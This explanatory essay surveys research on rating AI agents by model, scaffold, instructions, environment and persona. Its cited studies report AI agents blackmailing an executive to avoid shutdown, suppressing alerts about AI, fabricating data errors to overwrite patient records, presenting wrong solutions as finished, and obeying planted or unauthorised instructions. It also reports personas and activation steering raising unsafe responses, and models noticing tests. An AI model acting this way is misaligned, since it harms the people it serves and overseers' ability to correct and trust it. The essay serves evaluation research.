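For either model, pass rates differ between scaffolds by at most 8 points, or by up to 10 using the totals implied by a separate breakdown of the failures. The study has too few tasks to show that the scaffolds are equally good, since the largest gap could be anywhere from 0 to 18 points within the margin of error. But the results give no reason to think that the choice of scaffold determines whether these models succeed.

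Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and OpenCode reports about forty times as many tokens as Goose, roughly 26,000 per turn against 500 to 750. Vats and Golev regard this difference in cost as the main reason to rate the pair. The ratio looks too high, however. An agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn, so a few hundred tokens seems too few, and Goose's count may omit some. Vats and Golev consider the ratio sound, but they list differences in token accounting as one possible explanation. OpenHands and OpenCode report their totals in the same way, and these differ by a factor of 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax, with identical pass rates, which would still matter to anyone running thousands of tasks.

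The agents also failed differently. In OpenHands, the two models submitted a wrong solution as if it were finished on 6 and 8 of the 50 tasks. In Goose and OpenCode they never did, and in many of their failures the agent stopped without a solution. This difference might not matter to a company that checks every result, but a company that uses the agent's work without checking it should prefer an agent that gives up. A pass rate doesn't show which agents do this, because it counts both kinds of failure the same way.

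A larger comparison also found small differences between scaffolds for most models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a popular coding benchmark and ran three open models on its 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Kimi used half as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another, while GLM's use barely changed.

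GLM and Kimi solved at least 95% of these tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for any scaffold to help. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in the scaffold Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of more than 20 percentage points, while GLM stayed at 43 or 44. Strong models can also be sensitive to the scaffold, although Epoch AI says roughly that scaffolds matter mainly to weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the strongest models on the Mac tasks and gained more from a better scaffold than any other. Nobody seems able to predict yet which models will be sensitive, so a rater has to test for it. Dan and colleagues report their main results by "system", meaning the model, its reasoning effort and its scaffold together.

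### Instructions can change how an agent behaves

The operator's instructions are part of the agent. Benchmark studies usually hold them fixed, but they can greatly affect misconduct. In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which a model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Leading models at the time often threatened to expose him, some in more than 80% of runs.

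Independent researchers later repeated the experiment with seven smaller models, running each condition 100 times and using GPT-4o to judge the responses. Ministral 8B blackmailed the executive in 18% of runs. The rate rose to 68% when the researchers added a few permissive lines to its instructions, and fell to 8% when they added a safety instruction instead. Gemma 3 12B went from 28% to 61% with the permissive lines and to 15% with the safety instruction. In each comparison, the model, scaffold, scenario and emails stayed the same. Phi-4, a model of similar size, went only from 0% to 1% with the permissive lines. It mentioned the chance to use the affair in 56% of those runs, up from 23%, although it almost never blackmailed him.

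A model rating would work for Phi-4 here, since one number describes it under both sets of instructions. No single number describes Ministral accurately. A rating of 18% would falsely reassure an operator whose instructions happened to push the agent towards 68%, and a rating of 68% would be unfair to an operator who had written careful rules.

The same researchers then extended the work to 22 models and added scenarios in which the agent could leak secrets or let someone die. Safety instructions cut blackmail by DeepSeek V4 Flash from 95% to 10%, but didn't reduce it in the older DeepSeek Chat, where the rate went from 72% to 74%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the instructions cut leaks from 54% to 12%, but blackmail only from 99% to 64%. So an operator can't assume that a rule that works with one model will work with its successor, or that a rule that prevents one harm will prevent another.

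Five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, blackmailed in 0% or 1% of runs under every set of instructions. This is the best evidence in the study for rating the model, because whatever these companies changed in training worked even when the instructions didn't help. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote that the situation looked like a test, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently in real use. The permissive lines were also blunter than most companies would write, so Ministral's jump is better evidence of how far instructions can move a model than of how far they usually do.

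An agent's tools can also change how it behaves. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents covertly pursue goals of their own. They seldom did so by default, and adding snippets from real products' prompts rarely changed that. Instructions written to make an agent more driven could produce high rates of this behavior. Yet in one agent given such instructions, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%, with the model and instructions unchanged. That makes the propensity hard to attribute to the model alone, or even to the model and its instructions together.

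### Can anyone rate a product that keeps changing?

One objection is that agents change too often to be worth rating, since developers keep releasing new scaffold versions and operators can rewrite the instructions in a minute.

Kapoor and colleagues consider it unnecessary, and even counterproductive, to keep results fixed over time in downstream evaluation. A buyer wants to know about the product as it is now, including its current price. Rating the model instead wouldn't keep results fixed either, since testers also change their scaffolds, as Epoch did for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

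A practical answer is to rate a stated version and test again when something changes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) compares this to the tests programmers run after every edit. For this purpose, a sudden drop in the score matters more than the exact score, and can be a reason to go back to the previous version. Dan and colleagues suggest using their repaired benchmark this way. At least one system has solved each of its tasks, and recent systems solve nearly all of them, so a new failure on a task that those recent systems all solve deserves investigation.

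Repeated tests don't always have to run to the end. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes software that monitors an agent's run and stops it once the outcome looks clear. On one benchmark, it reproduced the ranking of 16 agents except that three moved by one place. The software had no earlier data on the agent it was judging, as would be the case with a new version. The method suits tests of skill much better than tests of conduct, because a run that stops early can't reveal a leak that would have happened in the last step.

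A retest needs more runs to detect a smaller change. If new instructions raised an agent's rate of misconduct from 18% to 68%, as they did for Ministral, 20 runs before and 20 after would almost certainly reveal the increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, a tester would need about 1,100 runs of each version. Frequent retesting can therefore catch an edit that makes an agent much worse, but it will miss many small deteriorations, which could add up over successive edits.

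The objection remains strongest for instructions. A company that sells an agent can retest each release of its scaffold, but it can't retest every customer's edits. It can instead test the agent under a range of instructions that customers might plausibly write and publish the worst result alongside the default one. For blackmail, the worst result would be 1% for Phi-4 and 68% for Ministral. Customers could then edit Phi-4's instructions within that range without making its rating out of date, but they would know to retest Ministral after any edit.

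## The case for rating the agent in its environment

Retesting an agent after every edit doesn't help when the change comes from outside the agent. A company can move an unedited agent from a private inbox to one that customers write to, or put it under a manager who pushes harder for results. Some researchers would therefore make the environment part of the unit of rating, which fixes four of the five arguments of p:

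R(model, scaffold, instructions, environment) = Σ w × p(model, scaffold, instructions, identity, environment)

Rating an agent in its environment leaves only the assigned identities to average over. This is the narrowest rating so far, since it gives no information about the same agent in other environments. Whether it is worth having depends on how much agents change from one environment to another.

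### Same result, different behaviour

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) write in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that evaluators have traditionally analysed the model, and that for agents the relevant unit is now the "agent-in-environment".

The argument starts from equifinality, which means reaching the same end by different routes. Two negotiators can win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Two coding agents can both pass every test, even though one has hard-coded the expected answers. A customer-service agent can earn a "satisfied" rating by solving the problem or by giving everyone a refund.

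Cherep and colleagues put this formally. Let M be the score and φ a property that somebody cares about, such as robustness. The score fails to identify the property if there are two agents, A and B, for which

M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

A behavioural test adds another measurement, T, which is taken from the record of what the agent did and differs whenever φ differs. For the coding agents, T could be the size and structure of the edit. For customer service agents, it could be how conversation length changes as complaints get harder, because an agent that handles every complaint identically is probably following a script.

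They want researchers to develop methods for inferring an agent's strategy from its sequence of actions, environments in which one detail can change while the rest stays fixed, and ways to study several agents adapting to each other. In earlier work, they and others intercepted the pages of a shopping site and altered prices, ratings and nudges. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all three.

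These are good reasons to look past the final score, but they don't show what to rate. In the formal definition, φ is a property of the agent alone, and the environment only reveals it. Cherep and colleagues even suggest testing whether an agent takes similar risks when shopping and when investing. An agent that did could have a rating for caution that doesn't specify an environment. The case for rating the agent in its environment therefore depends on evidence that agents behave differently in different environments.

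### Two claims about environments

"The environment matters" can mean that an agent's rating holds only for a stated environment, much as a car has one fuel consumption in town and another on the motorway. This could be called a conditional rating. It can also mean that the environment should have a rating of its own, as a road has an accident record whichever cars use it. An environment rating of this kind might cover a workplace or a deployment practice, meaning the way an organisation sets up and supervises its agents. It fixes only the environment and averages over the agents that might work there:

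R(environment) = Σ w × p(model, scaffold, instructions, identity, environment)

Conditional ratings are most useful when agents rank differently from one environment to another, because a buyer then needs results from a setting like its own. An environment rating is useful when a setting that is dangerous for one agent is dangerous for most of them. Frequent changes in ranking would also weaken the case for environment ratings.

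### The AISI propensity study

The most systematic evidence comes from *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It tested 23 models in 11 environments where they could engage in "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions that violate norms or people's intentions. In one, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the AI. In another, it filters spam and can hide a security alert about AI. Language models judged the behaviour using a written description of what to look for in each environment.

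The researchers varied 12 factors. They called six strategic, because these should matter to a system that pursues its own goals, and used the other six for comparison.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt gives the AI a goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Whether people's goals conflict with the AI's | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
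| Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether the prompt describes its reasoning as private | Label for the reasoning section |

The study collected 628,653 samples. For each one, software chose the value of every factor at random, independently of the others. Threats to the AI therefore appeared about equally often with and without human review, so the effect of one could not be mistaken for the effect of the other.

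Järviniemi and colleagues then fitted a logistic model to the results:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the factors, and each c is the effect of one factor. The number b sets the starting level, and in the pooled data each pair of model and environment had its own b. The equation is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds equal exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)), so each factor multiplies them by a fixed amount. An odds ratio of 2 would take a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%.

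Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much greater change than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are 4 points. They also doubt that an absolute rate can explain behaviour. If a model resists shutdown in a scenario that researchers wrote to provoke resistance, it may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or the scenario may be so leading that similar efforts could have got the model to do almost anything. Removing only the threat of shutdown helps separate these explanations. If the model interferes just as often without the threat, self-preservation is probably not the reason.

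Circular analysis, which uses the same observations both to select a test and to draw a conclusion from it, can distort this comparison. The models usually did nothing wrong in the first versions of the environments, so the researchers revised the environments until some models misbehaved. If they had kept the threat in place throughout, they would have tuned each environment to that exact version, and almost any later change, including removing the threat, would probably have lowered the rate of misbehavior. They instead tried their revisions on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and aimed to raise the average rate. They think this protects their comparisons between factors, but they don't claim it makes the environments realistic.

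The researchers compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each improved the statistical model's fit, averaging the improvement from adding it before the other group and from adding it after. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the total improvement, and for between 30% and 70% in most of the 17 AI models with enough data. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, calls the exact split somewhat arbitrary because a different choice of factors might have changed it.

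The individual factors are more informative. The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it to avoid misaligned behaviour, and telling it how independently to act. Goals and goal conflicts each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned action by roughly 1.5. When either had a clear effect on one model in one environment, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that these models weren't carefully calculating consequences.

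AISI counts the system prompt among its "environmental" factors. Three of the four most influential factors are sentences in that prompt, so they are part of the operator's instructions. The fourth, goal conflict, comes from the agent's surroundings, through long company messages about a change of strategy. On this point, the study supports rating the whole agent at least as much as it supports adding the environment to the rating.

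The differences between the 11 environments are better evidence for conditional ratings. The table shows how often four of the models misbehaved in three of these environments, averaged over the random factor values.

| Model | Corporate email assistant | Personal assistant asked to send an email | Security analyst compiling a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 59% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 4% | 99% |
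| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 would be far worse than GPT-5 mini for a company that wants an email assistant, but far better for one that wants an agent to compile reviews. This reversal is like the one in the invented example of models A and B, but much larger. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that some of the failures in the review task may be due to confusion, but an operator would still need to know about them. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved less than Claude Haiku 4.5 in all three settings, so not every comparison depends on the setting.

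### Supervisors, colleagues and institutions

An agent's supervisor and co-workers can also change its conduct. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six models in OpenClaw's software on 210 tasks and repeated every task in 16 versions of the surrounding organisation. They varied the supervisor, the other agents and the agent's long-term memory, each of which could be protective, neutral or harmful.

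The task and its risks stayed the same while the agent's supervisor, colleagues and memory varied. A protective supervisor supported the approval procedures, and a harmful one demanded immediate progress and asked the agent to act before anyone had checked. Harmful colleagues treated shortcuts as normal. A harmful memory contained resentment, conspiracy theories or past cases of acting first and asking later. Judge models checked each run for unauthorised disclosure, destructive actions and deficient work by comparing it with similar cases that people had already labelled.

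In an entirely neutral organisation, the six models misbehaved in 26.7% of runs on average. Switching the supervisor, the colleagues or the memory from protective to harmful raised each kind of misconduct by 21 to 48 points, and misconduct rose in every model. Luo and colleagues conclude that safety is not a fixed characteristic of the underlying model.

Part of the supervisor's effect may be obedience, because the harmful supervisor asks for restricted material and unapproved actions. The risk is real for a company whose managers make such demands, but the experiment doesn't show that a bad-tempered manager would be enough to make an agent careless.

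Institutional framing may matter even when nobody asks for misconduct. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 jobs in which honest work would miss a performance target. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 declared without evidence that the other 25 patients' laboratory results were data entry errors, and overwrote them.

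Two of the jobs are nearly the same technically. In both, the agent analyses experimental data, checks whether the results reach a statistical threshold and writes a report. The models committed misconduct in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a government research grant. Li, Fung and colleagues suggest that the models may have perceived different risks or responsibilities in the two roles.

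The contrast is large, but each figure comes from at most 24 runs, one for each model under two wordings of the task. The researchers also chose this pair from 40 jobs after seeing a striking difference, so it is probably not typical. The roles came from the prompts, so the contrast is partly an effect of instructions. It is still a reason not to assume that an agent will behave the same way in two jobs because the tools and steps are similar. The framing made no difference for Claude Opus 4.7, which committed no misconduct in any of its 80 runs.

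### When the world doesn't cooperate

Environments can also affect whether an agent completes its task. Most benchmarks contain only the records that a task needs, and nobody interferes. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, and added up to four hazards to each. They kept the user's request and the correct result the same in every version, so any extra failures came from the environment.

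The first hazard is a message from a person who has no authority over the task. A user might ask the agent to set a particular password, and an acquaintance might email to suggest a different one. The second is an instruction planted in a record, such as a fake email asking for the new password. The third is a request that would take the agent into an app the task doesn't involve. The fourth is a tool error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through. An agent that retries without checking might pay somebody twice.

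Across 16 models and 202,290 runs, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% in the clean world to 31.3% with all the hazards present. Messages from people without authority had the largest effect, causing models to fail an average of 42% of the tasks they would otherwise have passed. Planted instructions, which get much more attention from security researchers, caused them to fail 10%. The table gives pass rates for five of the models.

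| Model | Clean world | Message from someone without authority | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 45.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 32.8% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 24.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 39.8% | 34.7% | 25.5% |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth of the 16 in the clean world and first with all the hazards, while Gemini 3.8 Flash drops from joint third to eighth. A buyer comparing only their clean scores would slightly prefer Gemini, but Gemini solves fewer than half as many tasks as Astra once other people can interfere.

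Lia and Roy Dipta stress that the strongest models fall furthest. This is true in percentage points, since the five best lose 47 points on average and the five weakest lose 24. But the weakest start with much lower scores, and as a share of their clean scores they lose more, about 56% compared with about 50% for the five best. The figures therefore aren't evidence that better models are more fragile, though they do show that a high score in a clean world is a poor guide to which of the leading models will cope best in a messier one.

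### Can an environment have its own rating?

Workerville provides the best evidence for rating environments separately, because an organisation that is risky for one model is usually risky for another. Luo and colleagues ranked the 16 organisations by how often each model misbehaved in them, then compared the rankings between models. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the median agreement between two models was 0.87 for disclosure, 0.70 for destructive actions and 0.72 for deficient work.

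This similarity also weakens the case for conditional ratings. If organisations rank in nearly the same order for every model, testers might rate agents and workplaces separately and combine the results, without testing each agent in each workplace. But the size of the effects may still differ between models. The table compares the neutral organisation with one that has a harmful supervisor and protective colleagues.

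| Model | Neutral organisation | Harmful supervisor, protective colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 25.2% | 49.3% |
| HY-3 | 12.9% | 23.3% |

Misconduct increased for all six models, so an environment rating would correctly mark the second organisation as riskier. But a company could not learn from that rating that Claude and Gemini are almost level in the neutral organisation and more than 23 points apart in the second. The model also matters a great deal, since HY-3 misbehaved less with the harmful supervisor than any of the other five did in the neutral organisation.

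In AISI's study, adding irrelevant material to the environment raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. A workplace rating that deducted points for irrelevant material would therefore be right for only some agents.

Another problem with rating an environment by checklist is that the effects of its parts don't simply add together. In Workerville, disclosure rose from 16.5% of runs with no harmful influence to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with three. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third harmful cue may add redundancy or conflict, but they haven't tested this. Adding a protective supervisor and protective colleagues would improve an environment's checklist score. But when an agent had a harmful memory, adding both raised misconduct by 14.5 points, with increases in all six models.

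Lia and Roy Dipta also found that their hazards lowered scores by a total of 67.3 points when planted one at a time but only 38.2 when planted together, probably because several of them spoil the same tasks. An inspector who added up the separate losses would therefore greatly overstate the combined damage.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) makes the bolder claim that deployment practice, not the model's capability, determines whether an agent complies with the rules. The experiment simulates a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and 415 contact records. An agent has to email quarterly results to current clients who are professional investors and have consented to marketing. Only 14 contacts meet all three conditions. A simulated manager then complains up to six times that the agent has reached too few people, but never permits it to relax a condition.

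The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the system prompt included the conditions, and in 13 of 15 when the prompt described it only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. With the vaguer prompt, it reached as many as 220 people. After four controls were added to that version, including limits on the contact search and a check before each email, the agent emailed no ineligible people in any run.

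The results support a narrower claim than Voroshilov makes. The study changed the system prompt, which is part of the agent. It also used only one model, apart from two shortened runs with GPT-4o, so it can't show that the choice of model matters less than the prompt. Voroshilov has a commercial interest in AI governance advice, developed the controls, and was the only person to judge the breaches.

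One finding does concern the environment. When few contacts in the firm's records had given consent, the agent dropped the consent condition in all 15 runs. With different records, it kept that condition and dropped the one about professional investors. Voroshilov's explanation is that the agent gives up whichever condition involves the smallest loss in numbers, but this doesn't fit well, because the agent's choice gained more contacts than the alternative in one case and fewer in the other. Whatever the reason, two firms could install the same agent and break different rules because their data differ.

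The experiment also showed behaviour that an outcome score would miss. Even with the conditions in its prompt, the agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs, but it emailed them in only four. A reviewer who read only the sent emails would not see the near misses in the other 11 runs.

Raters can also score the set-up directly, before the agent does anything. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, had a panel of language models rate an agent's context, meaning its instructions, tool descriptions, reference material and memory. The panel used seven criteria, such as whether the role is clear and whether trusted instructions are separate from outside text. The context score did not affect the behaviour scores, so a link between the two would not be circular. The table shows the averages over 300 conversations in customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting,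 with behaviour and context both out of 10.

| Context | Context score | Behaviour score | Critical failures per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Structured | 8.1 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Structured, with added safeguards | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The score separates a bad set-up from a decent one, but the safeguards raised the score further while behaviour got slightly worse. Across the conversations, each criterion correlated with the behaviour it should predict, at 0.40 to 0.63. For example, better reference material went with fewer invented facts. But these correlations can't show which improvement helped, because nearly all the criteria improved together between the poor and the structured context.

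Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software produced both sets of scores, so an independent replication would be valuable. Most of what the panel rated is also part of the agent. The method could still be useful to an operator as an inexpensive inspection before testing, since rewriting a vague prompt is usually easier than replacing a model.

### Sampling environments and rating classes of them

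Nobody can test an agent in every environment. AISI's 12 factors allow about 7.4 million combinations in an environment that includes all of them, and a real office varies in far more than 12 ways.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested a random sample of the possible combinations of factor values, which is enough to estimate each factor's average effect. But they built the 11 environments by hand instead of sampling them, so their averages are better evidence about other combinations of the same factors than about other jobs. They consider the small number of truly different environments a major limit on the strength of their evidence.

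More rollouts don't remove this limit. Suppose an agent's rate of misconduct varies between environments with a standard deviation of 30 points. Testing it in 11 randomly chosen environments would leave a standard error of about 9 points, however many times the tester repeated each one. With 100 environments, the standard error would be 3 points. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually run a few rollouts in each of many environments rather than thousands in each of a few.

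The sample also has to represent real use. AISI tuned its environments to provoke misbehaviour, and some models' outputs included remarks that they were being tested. Li, Fung and colleagues state that their scores can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen in real use. Small choices in building a scenario can also alter the result. In Lia and Roy Dipta's tests, models lost 3.6% of their passes when planted instructions arrived by email and 24.3% when they arrived by text message. These studies are good evidence that an agent's surroundings can change its behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how often or how much they do so in ordinary offices.

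A company can test an agent in conditions closer to its own by drawing past jobs at random from its records and rebuilding them as tests. Each kind of job would then count toward the average roughly in proportion to its share of the company's real work. An outside evaluator seldom has such records, so for a public rating it would be more practical to divide environments into classes and report a result for each.

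The classes need to follow whatever changes behaviour, which may not be the type of task. A scheme based on tasks and tools would group the journal submission with the grant renewal, and its average would describe neither. A more promising basis is whether anyone besides the user can write to the records the agent reads, which operators can determine for their own systems. A report on GPT-6 Astra could then give a pass rate of 91% where nobody interferes and 67% where other people may contradict the user. The second class might itself need dividing by channel, because planted instructions did much more harm in text messages than in emails.

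## The case for rating the assigned identity

The ratings so far average over the assigned identities in the test, as though the difference between a blunt critic and a patient tutor hardly mattered. People who want ratings to give identity more weight make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an agent's name, role, character and values change what it does, so a rating that leaves them out is incomplete. The second is that an agent's track record should be attached to its name, because a named agent can outlast a conversation, the computer it runs on and the version of the model inside it.

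The claims lead to different ratings. If identity is a cause of behaviour, a rater can add it to the four things that a rating of the agent in its environment already fixes. That leaves nothing to average over, so the rating describes a single configuration. If identity should carry the record, the rater fixes the identity and lets everything else change:

R(identity) = Σ w × p(model, scaffold, instructions, identity, environment)

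A rating of the assigned identity combines results from all the models, scaffolds, instructions and environments used under the agent's name. This rating is useful only if the agent behaves in much the same way across them. An identity could strongly affect every model and the agent could still behave differently from one setup to another, so evidence that identity affects behavior isn't automatically evidence for keeping records by name.

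### Thirteen agents on one forum

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, put 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. For a week, each agent woke about every 20 minutes, giving roughly 400 sessions, and followed the same routine of reading new posts, commenting on some and posting if it had something to say. A control agent used OpenClaw's default files and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had a different identity file (SOUL.md), four had a different model, and four had different operating rules (AGENTS.md), which changed how freely the agent could act and whether it kept any memory.

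The four identities were Explainer, Contrarian, Mirror and Oracle, which was meant to speak rarely but with certainty. The table shows the lowest and highest results in each of the three groups, all of which include the control.

| What varied | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 9–261 | 0–23 | 3–33 | 4–9 |
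| Model | 92–216 | 0–8 | 11–20 | 1–8 |
| Operating rules | 66–93 | 5–19 | 5–11 | 4–11 |

The wordiest identity wrote 28 times as many words per message as the briefest, compared with a factor of 2.3 between models and 1.4 between sets of rules. On this basis, the paper's abstract calls personality the dominant lever. Its later discussion concludes that no layer dominates on every measure. This fits the table better, because identity made the least difference of any layer to how many communities an agent joined.

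The size of the effect on length also depends heavily on one agent. Oracle averaged nine words because its file more or less prescribed that, and without Oracle the factor of 28 falls to about 3. Wilson and colleagues chose the identities to be as different as possible, but they didn't choose the models that way. The result shows how much an identity file can change an agent's style, but it is much weaker evidence of how much ordinary identity files do.

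The design has other weaknesses. With only one agent per condition, nobody can tell how much two identical agents would have differed. The prompt that woke the agents also varied between groups. In every session, agents with different identities were reminded to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while agents with different models were told only to engage with the platform. The reminder probably strengthened the effect of identity. It also complicates the comparison of models, because the Gemini agent there is the control, which received the reminder. All the measures concern style, so they can't show whether Contrarian would be more likely than Mirror to leak a password.

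### Personas and harmful requests

Safety researchers usually call an assigned identity a persona. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 personas based on five personality traits that psychologists commonly measure and on darker types such as narcissism. They put a description of each persona, about 50 words long, at the start of the prompt for four open models, then sent the models about 380 harmful requests on subjects such as violence, privacy and hacking. Another model judged whether each response was unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for four of the personas.

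| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopath | 27.6% | 53.3% | 38.3% | 48.2% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 42.0% | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| Chaotic risk-taker | 18.4% | 52.5% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Conscientious cooperator | 3.8% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |

On Gemma, the rate ranged from 7% for a highly agreeable persona to 53% for the psychopath. The averages for the four models ranged only from 17% to 32%. By this comparison, the choice of persona appears about three times as important as the choice of model, but averaging over the personas hides much of the difference between models. For the chaotic risk-taker alone, changing the model moves the rate by 34 points.

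Few companies would deliberately give an assistant the character of a psychopath. But someone could easily make a brainstorming assistant high in openness, the trait associated with curiosity and imagination, without thinking of it as a safety decision. On Gemma, a persona high in openness gave unsafe responses to 33% of requests, compared with 11% for a neutral persona.

The personas ranked in a similar order on different models. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Similarly, organisations in Workerville that are risky for one model are usually risky for others. The persona result gives some support to rating an identity separately. A reviewer could reasonably flag a reckless character before knowing which model would play it, but could not predict the rate.

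The effect also depends on how someone installs the persona. When Li, Yang and colleagues added five harmless sample dialogues in the persona's voice, the psychopath persona's rate of unsafe responses fell from 53% to 10% on Gemma but rose slightly on Qwen3.5-9B, from 38% to 41%. A separate test with neutral dialogues suggested that harmless examples make a model a little more careful whatever the persona.

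The researchers also tried activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs rather than changing its prompt. Steering Llama towards conscientiousness and agreeableness, the traits of the conscientious cooperator, raised unsafe responses from 4% to 82%. In that model, the internal direction for conscientiousness points away from the one associated with refusing. Operators who write identity files don't steer activations, but developers might, and a rating of "the cooperative persona" would badly mislead them.

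All these tests used single questions and extreme traits, and none gave the model tools. They are good evidence that identity can affect safety, but they don't measure how often an agent with an ordinary persona would misbehave during its work.

### Some models hardly respond to a persona

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested conduct in a repeated game. Two players talk, then each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they get 3 points each. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, they get 1 each. Each of 20 personas played 15 rounds on each of four small open models, at two temperature settings, against an opponent run by GPT-4.1 mini.

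Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most, while self-interested and analytical ones were more likely to steal from an opponent who split. But Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most sessions whatever their persona. Most of the variety came from the two Gemma models. Phi-4's rate of blackmail had also barely changed when researchers gave it permissive instructions. For a model like Phi-4, stating the assigned identity adds little to a rating of its conduct, although the identity may still change how it talks.

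The differences between personas are only suggestive. The analytical group contains two personas, and the opponent had no fixed strategy, so a persona that met a more aggressive opponent might have stolen in response. All the games were in Portuguese, and language can change how models play.

### How an identity fades

An identity can also lose its effect during a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some were interviews about the character, and others were ordinary requests from real users, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each one to see how the answers changed over time.

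The models gradually went back to behaving as they did without a persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from the model's normal ones had fallen by 41%. The personas faded faster when users asked for help with tasks, which is what most agents are for. Larger models kept their personas better, but not completely. The persona description stayed in the prompt and the conversations fitted well within the models' context limits, so the models still had access to the description.

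At the start of a conversation, models with a persona complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one, but the gap closed as the conversation went on. When Gemma 3 27B played Lestat, it began to answer a violent question at the start but refused it after 102 rounds. These models became safer because their personas faded. An identity that makes an agent more careful might fade in the same way and leave the agent less safe, but the study didn't test one.

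A tester who asks one question per conversation therefore tends to measure a persona at its strongest. This matters less for ordinary chats, since over 99.9% of conversations in a large collection of real chats were shorter than these. It matters more for agents like those on Moltbook, which kept a single session going for a week, with the software summarising older material as the session filled up.

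### A record that follows the name

Suppose an accountant has an agent named Ada that sorts her invoices. Over a year, she moves Ada from a laptop to a server and replaces the model twice, but keeps Ada's name, character and notes about clients. She would probably say she had used one agent all year, and if a colleague asked whether Ada was reliable, she would answer from the whole year's experience. A rating of any one of the three models would cover only part of that history.

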